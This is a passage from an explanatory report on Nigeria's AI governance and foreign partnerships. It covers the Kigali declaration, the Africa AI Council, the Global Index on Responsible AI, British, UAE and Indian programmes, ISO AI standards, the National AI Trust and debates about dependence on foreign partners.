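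Funding is another weakness. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) assessed 20 African countries on twelve points of policy design and delivery. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, and Kenya, helped by a $1.1 billion budget, was close behind. Few governments had backed their strategies with budgets, laws or monitoring. Folake Balogun, covering the report for the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, wrote that Nigeria's implementation was impressive but its committed financing fell short.

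### Kigali, the Africa AI Council and Addis Ababa

Nigeria has been more visible in African AI diplomacy since 2025. On 4 April that year, 52 African countries, the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development, signed a declaration on AI in Kigali, Rwanda. C4IR Rwanda's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Nigeria as a signatory. Unlike the Bletchley text, it ends with a statement that authorised ministers and officials had signed it. Tech Labari's *Africa Launches Landmark AI Declaration at Global Summit in Kigali* names Tijani among the ministers in its account of the launch.

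The signatories of the Africa Declaration promised to support national policies in line with the AU strategy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Delegates at the Global AI Summit on Africa signed the Africa Declaration*. Nigeria has therefore backed the continental strategy in an international declaration, although its own strategy does not appear to cite it. The signatories also planned African-controlled computing infrastructure and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, according to CIL's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology In International Law* (2025), a newsletter from a research centre in Singapore. Whether Nigeria has promised money to the fund is unconfirmed.

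Others did most of the organising for the Africa AI Declaration. The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025) credits the technology company Qhala, Smart Africa and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution with facilitating it, with support from the Gates Foundation. People from Qhala and the Rwandan centre had also contributed to Nigeria's national strategy. Since nearly every African country signed the declaration, Nigeria's signature is weak evidence of any special commitment.

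Nigeria's seat on the Africa AI Council is more distinctive. Smart Africa's board set up the 15-member council in November 2025. Tijani is one of its seven ministers, alongside those from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a press release, describes a selection process that was run by Smart Africa, the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and drew more than 400 applications.

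The council makes recommendations, so Tijani has a say in what it proposes but no power over other governments. Google, Microsoft, the telecoms company Orange and the Gates Foundation also have representatives on it. They bring money and expertise, but their presence may worry those who want Africa to depend less on foreign companies.

Tijani also met Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, in Addis Ababa, TechandBiz reported. They discussed possible AU participation in Project BRIDGE, Nigeria's $2 billion fibre network, especially its energy supply. They also discussed shared computing infrastructure for AI, the next meeting of Africa's technology ministers and a united African position before the ITU's 2026 leadership elections in Doha. TechandBiz reported no signed agreement or AU funding. Tijani's interest in shared computing is closer to the AU's approach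 than the mainly national plans in Nigeria's 2024 draft are.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

In July 2026, Nigeria ranked 38th of 135 countries, and first in Africa, in the Global Index on Responsible AI, up 42 places. It scored 45.93 out of 100, compared with 29.68 for South Africa, which came second in Africa, and an African average of 21.79. These figures are from allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026). According to Eleanya's *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* (2026), Nigeria overtook Egypt and Kenya. The index independently supports the government's June claim that Nigeria ranked best in Africa for AI governance.

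According to *Nigeria tops Africa, ranks 38th globally in AI governance* (Nnamani, 2026), the Global Center on AI Governance publishes the index, now in its second edition. The index assesses how effectively countries are building the frameworks, institutions and safeguards needed for responsible AI. Nigeria's scores varied widely across the index's five areas.

| Area | Nigeria's score out of 100 |
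|---|---|
| AI use in public service | 23.65 |
| Labour and skills | 40.85 |
| Ethics and sustainability | 49.63 |
| Inclusion and diversity | 52.06 |
| Trust and safety | 63.45 |

The centre praised Nigeria for combining AI skills training with protection for children's personal data. Tijani said the result reflected deliberate work to build an inclusive and responsible AI sector.

A common objection is that the index gives more credit for frameworks than for practice. Whitehead (2026) pointed out in the headline of *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index* that leading the index is not the same as deploying AI. Nigeria's low score for AI use in public service supports this distinction, but it also shows that the index takes some account of practice. Safeguards are valuable even where governments use little AI, because people also encounter it through private companies.

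The results also depend on what researchers choose to measure. Egypt and Ethiopia came top in Onunwa and Shehu's assessment, but neither is in the African top six in the Global Index. Fola Adeleke of the Global Center on AI Governance, which publishes the index, contributed to Nigeria's national strategy, and the centre praised that strategy in its assessment. Readers should know of this connection, though it is not evidence of bias.

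## Nigeria's AI partnerships with the UK, the US, the UAE and others

Nigeria's AI partnerships consist mostly of aid projects, training and offers of cooperation. Nigeria has no confirmed treaty with another state specifically on AI. The closest is a general trade agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

| Partner | Instrument | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI for Development | November 2023 | Aid programme |
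| UK | Workshop on AI standards | October 2026 | Training |
| US | AI conference in Lagos | September 2024 | Talks |
| UAE | Comprehensive economic partnership | January 2026 | Signed trade agreement |
| UAE | AI fund for Africa | November 2025 | Announcement |
| BRICS | Partner-country status | January 2025 | Diplomatic status |
| India | Shared AI infrastructure | Early 2026 | Public offer |
| Digital Public Goods Alliance | Membership | October 2025 | Voluntary commitments |
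| Meta and Publica AI | GovGuide assistant | May 2026 | Joint project |

### British funding for AI research

Britain launched its AI for Development programme on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. Britain promised £38 million towards an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, according to the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023). The aims included at least eight research labs at African universities and help with regulation for at least ten countries. Britain also promised to invest in postgraduate research skills and locally focused datasets for Nigeria, but it gave no sum.

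The British contribution later rose to £53 million, according to *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO). With money from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the programme has £63.6 million for work in Africa and Asia until March 2029. Nigeria's share is unknown. FCDO's programme page, also titled *AI for Development*, lists the location only as "Developing countries, unspecified".

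The clearest benefit to Nigeria has been university research. TechCabal's *Inside the Artificial Intelligence & Robotics Lab at the University of Lagos* (2025) reports that Chika Yinka-Banjo and colleagues at the university received British and Canadian money in the second quarter of 2025 to build AI learning assistants for places with poor internet connections. One researcher who had been preparing to apply abroad stayed in Nigeria to take a PhD place on the project.

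The FCDO's review lists Nigeria among 11 African countries with established labs, but elsewhere describes the Nigerian lab as "soon to be established". By August 2025, Nigeria had a lab on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, which featured at a meeting of the programme's researchers in Kigali, according to fundsforNGOs (2025).

Some of this work predates the Bletchley summit. In the programme's first phase, Canada and Sweden gave the University of Lagos 1.25 million Canadian dollars for a research network on AI in education, according to the university's *UNILAG Wins Grant to Lead Artificial Intelligence Research in Africa*. Data Science Nigeria and a university in Benin were partners.

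There is less detail about benefits outside universities. The FCDO reported that women farmers in Nigeria had helped design an AI tool for growing and selling the Nsukka yellow pepper. Chapman (2026), in *Baroness Chapman's speech on transforming scientific discovery at the Global Partnerships Conference*, cited assistive technology for Nigerian pupils with visual impairments. The minister did not say how many pupils used it. The FCDO scored the programme A+ for its first year, but the score mostly reflected grants, events, publications and new labs, because the FCDO had set no targets for wider outcomes.

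The FCDO measures the programme's effect on policy by counting the countries whose scores improve in the Global Index on Responsible AI, and it lists the release of the index's first edition among the programme's achievements. It also reported that researchers with grants from the programme had contributed to Nigeria's national AI strategy. British and Canadian funding may therefore have contributed to Nigeria's rise in the 2026 index, but it is hard to judge how much, because the Nigerian government also did its own work on the strategy and on skills.

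Two of the programme's largest regional facilities went to South Africa. The UK government has announced that the University of Cape Town will host a hub for AI safety, security and peace, and it announced a computing hub there in *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026). The computing hub is meant for innovators across Africa, so Nigerians may be able to use it, but Nigeria will not control it.

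The programme gives Britain diplomatic influence and research links. One of its stated aims was to make at least five African countries influential in the global conversation on AI, which would give Britain more partners in the process it began at Bletchley. A large expansion looks unlikely, given that the FCDO has allocated its global technology directorate £70 million for the three years from 2026/27, according to ICTworks.

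### The standards workshop

The Digital Access Programme, a separate British aid programme that supports digital policy and skills, funded a four-day workshop on AI governance in October 2026 for senior Nigerian officials, regulators and technology practitioners. The British Standards Institution (BSI), Britain's national standards body, ran the workshop with NCAIR, according to THISDAY's *UK, Nigeria Collaborate on AI Governance, Digital Transformation* (2026). Participants studied two international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, according to allAfrica's *UK, Nigeria Deepen Collaboration On AI Governance, Digital Transformation* (2026).

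ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. The organisation first decides which activities and AI systems to cover. Its leaders then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, choose controls to reduce them, and examine how each system could affect individuals and society. The organisation must keep records, check that staff are competent, run internal audits and correct failures. An outside auditor can certify that it meets the requirements.

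ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk and is not meant for certification. An organisation identifies what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and consequences, decides which risks are acceptable and treats the rest. It repeats this throughout a system's life. A pension agency with a chatbot, for example, would consider whether wrong answers could cost people money, test the chatbot in each language it offers, give users a way to reach a human, and review complaints after launch.

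Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Neither sets a minimum accuracy for AI models or a threshold for dangerous capabilities, so certification is evidence of an organised process but does not prove that a particular model is safe. That evidence is useful to Nigerian ministries and banks that buy AI, but the standards do little to address the frontier risks ministers discussed at Seoul.

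NCAIR's Olubunmi Ajala said the collaboration had built "genuine, sovereign institutional capacity" and called for a permanent group of practitioners from across government. The workshop trained officials, but there is no report yet that a Nigerian public body has been certified. The benefits for Britain are partly commercial. Grace Bell of the British High Commission linked common standards to trade and investment. BSI sells training and certification, so it could gain customers if Nigerian organisations adopt the standards.

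### The National AI Trust

Another British institution, Warwick Business School, helped with the design of Nigeria's proposed National AI Trust by hosting a two-day meeting about it in London in June 2026. The trust is to guide the next phase of Nigeria's AI adoption, investment and responsible innovation, according to the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy's *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School*. Tijani also wants it to help Africa gain a voice in AI beyond "the US and the West".

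Tijani studied at Warwick Business School, whose academics gave talks on how to design the trust and keep it independent, according to the school. Staff from Microsoft, Goldman Sachs and UNESCO also attended the meeting. There is no confirmation that the school has a continuing role, and its hosting of the meeting did not make the trust a British government project.

So far the trust has cabinet approval, a partly public membership and a design process. Blueprint's *FG appoints Aigboje Aig-Imoukhuede into National AI Trust* reported the appointment of the chairman of Access Holdings, a Nigerian banking group. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025) lists the trust as active, but Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* lists it as under deliberation since June 2026, which fits the evidence better.

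Further meetings followed in Lagos on 29 July and Abuja on 4 August. CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* says participants discussed how the trust would achieve its aims, gain a lasting legal basis, secure independent funding and select its members fairly. These basic questions were still under discussion eighteen months after the cabinet approved the trust. The legal question is pressing because Nigeria has a presidential election in 2027, and a later government could easily drop a body that rests only on a presidential directive.

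The trust's independence is also unsettled. Warwick Business School said it would be separate from the government, but Blueprint had reported in 2025 that Tijani and the science minister would chair it. The government may have changed that plan since. CcHUB, a Nigerian innovation company that Tijani co-founded and once led, is in charge of research and design, with support from the MacArthur Foundation. This help can speed up the work, but it gives the government more reason to publish how it will choose members and handle conflicts of interest.

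### The United States

Nigeria and the United States hold their main official dialogue through a Binational Commission, which met in Abuja in April 2024. That September, the US government held a conference in Lagos called Global Inclusivity and AI: Africa. Neither meeting is confirmed to have led to a signed AI agreement or dedicated funding for Nigeria.

American government aid for AI shrank after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had been a partner in the collaboration launched at Bletchley and had agreed to help fund a computing project. By April 2025, the FCDO was describing USAID's involvement as "previous", and the Trump administration closed the agency that July. When Britain announced the Cape Town computing hub in February 2026, it named Canada as its partner.

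In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule limiting sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Nigeria. The basic limit was about 50,000 advanced processors per country through 2027, and orders of up to about 1,700 did not count towards it. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The limit would probably have had little immediate effect on Nigeria, where money and electricity are tighter constraints on large data centres. How later American export rules treat Nigeria is unconfirmed.

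American companies and foundations have remained active in Nigerian AI. In geopolitique.eu's *A Conversation With Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's Minister of Innovation* (2024), Tijani put Google's support for Nigerian AI researchers, training and startups at about $1.7 million. The MacArthur Foundation and Meta took part in Nigerian government AI projects in 2026. These ties depend less on who governs in Washington, but companies and foundations can also withdraw, and they have no treaty obligations to Nigeria.

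### The UAE

In January 2026, Nigeria and the UAE signed a comprehensive economic partnership agreement that mainly concerns trade and investment. Easier trade could help Nigerian technology companies reach Gulf customers and help Emirati companies sell computing services in Nigeria, but no specific AI project under the agreement has been confirmed.

At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the UAE announced a $1 billion fund for AI projects in African countries, in fields such as education, health and climate adaptation. The Emirati government calls it AI for Development, the same name as the British programme, but the two are separate. The fund is large compared with the British programme. Nigeria could receive money from it but has no confirmed allocation.

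### China, BRICS and India

Nigeria became a partner country of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, in January 2025. Partners can attend some meetings and endorse the group's documents, but they are not full members.

BRICS leaders issued a statement in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 calling for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance and for developing countries to have fairer access to the technology. President Bola Tinubu attended the summit, but it is unconfirmed whether Nigeria formally endorsed the statement. The statement is close to the position Nigeria took when it sponsored China's UN resolution on capacity-building, so Nigeria would have had little reason to object.

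Later that month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Nigeria's membership is unconfirmed, and neither its BRICS status nor its vote at the UN would make it a member. Nigeria and China declared a comprehensive strategic partnership in September 2024, but no AI agreement under it is confirmed. Tijani told geopolitique.eu that he admired the way Chinese farmers use livestreams to sell directly to customers, and saw this as a reason to invest in rural internet access.

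India has made a more concrete offer. Its High Commissioner, Singh (2026), wrote in *India AI Impact Summit 2026* that India planned to build large-scale public AI infrastructure and open it to partners. Singh argued that Nigerian developers and public agencies could then avoid expensive licences and foreign computing costs. The plan is modelled on India's earlier sharing of its digital identity and payment systems. India would also gain support for its claim to speak for developing countries on AI.

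Singh did not say how much computing power Nigeria would get, what it would cost or when access would start. There is no confirmed agreement to carry out the offer. Indian computing power would still come from a foreign supplier, though having a second supplier could help Nigeria negotiate.

### Open software and GovGuide

The Digital Public Goods Alliance promotes open software, data and AI systems that governments can adapt and share. *The Government of Nigeria has joined the Digital Public Goods Alliance* (Matos, 2025) announced Nigeria's membership on 7 October 2025, after a launch event in New York the previous month. Nigeria committed to using more of these goods in public services, training people to work with them and writing a national guide for government agencies.

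The examples in the announcement are OpenCRVS for recording births and deaths, DHIS2 for managing health data, and KoboToolbox for collecting survey data. None is mainly an AI product, so the immediate value to AI policy is indirect. Reliable public records can support later AI services, and open code makes it easier to change contractors. The alliance gains a large member state and possible Nigerian contributions. The announcement did not include a grant to Nigeria.

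In May 2026 the government unveiled GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that helps people use public services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Publica AI built it with the ministry, NCAIR and Meta, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026). The partnership gives Nigerians information in more languages and Meta a role in a national public service. The cost, the contract terms and the number of users are unconfirmed.

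### Dependence and the case for many partners

The case that Nigeria depends too heavily on outsiders is strongest in research funding, where a lab that relies on foreign sponsors has to follow their priorities or go without money. Yinka-Banjo set up the Lagos robotics lab with a Canadian grant and told TechCabal that "there's no government helping us". Foreign sponsors had paid for most of the lab's applied projects, and many preferred programmes for children to advanced research.

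Nigerian public money has since gone to the same university. In April 2026, the federal government, the UN Development Programme and Nigeria's Tertiary Education Trust Fund launched an AI innovation centre there, according to UNDP's *Nigeria Flags Off AI UniPod at University of Lagos* (2026). In June, the government also announced a $7.5 million fund for AI in public institutions, according to Oluokun's *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* (2026). The source of that money is unconfirmed, so the fund is not yet evidence of greater independence.

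Tijani argues that working with many partners can build local capacity that the government cannot build alone. In the geopolitique.eu interview, he mentioned the Gates Foundation's work on digital public services, Microsoft and Google's support for startups and training, and a French-backed fund for creative and technology companies. He rejected the idea that poorer countries should treat AI as charity or simply adapt the EU's AI Act. He also argued that buying AI "off the shelf" would never deliver its full value, because Nigeria needed people who could train models on its own archives and government data.

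Nigeria's ability to replace one partner with another matters more than how many partners it has. Google, Microsoft and the Gates Foundation can all pay for training, so Nigeria could manage without one of them. Replacing the supplier of a system that a ministry uses every day would be harder. In the allAfrica article, Glory Chidera Madueke argued that government contracts should guarantee the right to inspect AI systems, and that agencies need staff who can test them. Without both, officials might be unable to explain a harmful decision or find the cause of an error.

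Nigeria's Data Protection Act already gives people a right not to face significant decisions made solely by automated processing, with some exceptions. But the data protection regulator has found that many organisations ignore the requirement for human involvement, especially in credit scoring. A foreign supplier can make this problem worse, though weak enforcement would leave people exposed even if every system were Nigerian.

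Foreign standards are a smaller worry. ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and decide which risks it will accept, so it leaves more room for local choices than a copied law would. Consultant and certification costs could still favour large companies over Nigerian startups.

Nigeria's technology agency shares part of the concern about dependence. In November 2026 it called for deliberate investment and for priority to be given to indigenous technology (Alimi, 2026, *NITDA calls for local technology development to strengthen AI trust*). Tijani sees a business opportunity in digitising African data that AI models lack, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria’s tech minister Bosun Tijani says AI will transform Nigeria*. Such data could give Nigeria bargaining power, but if it only sells the data to foreign developers, it may end up paying for models built from it.
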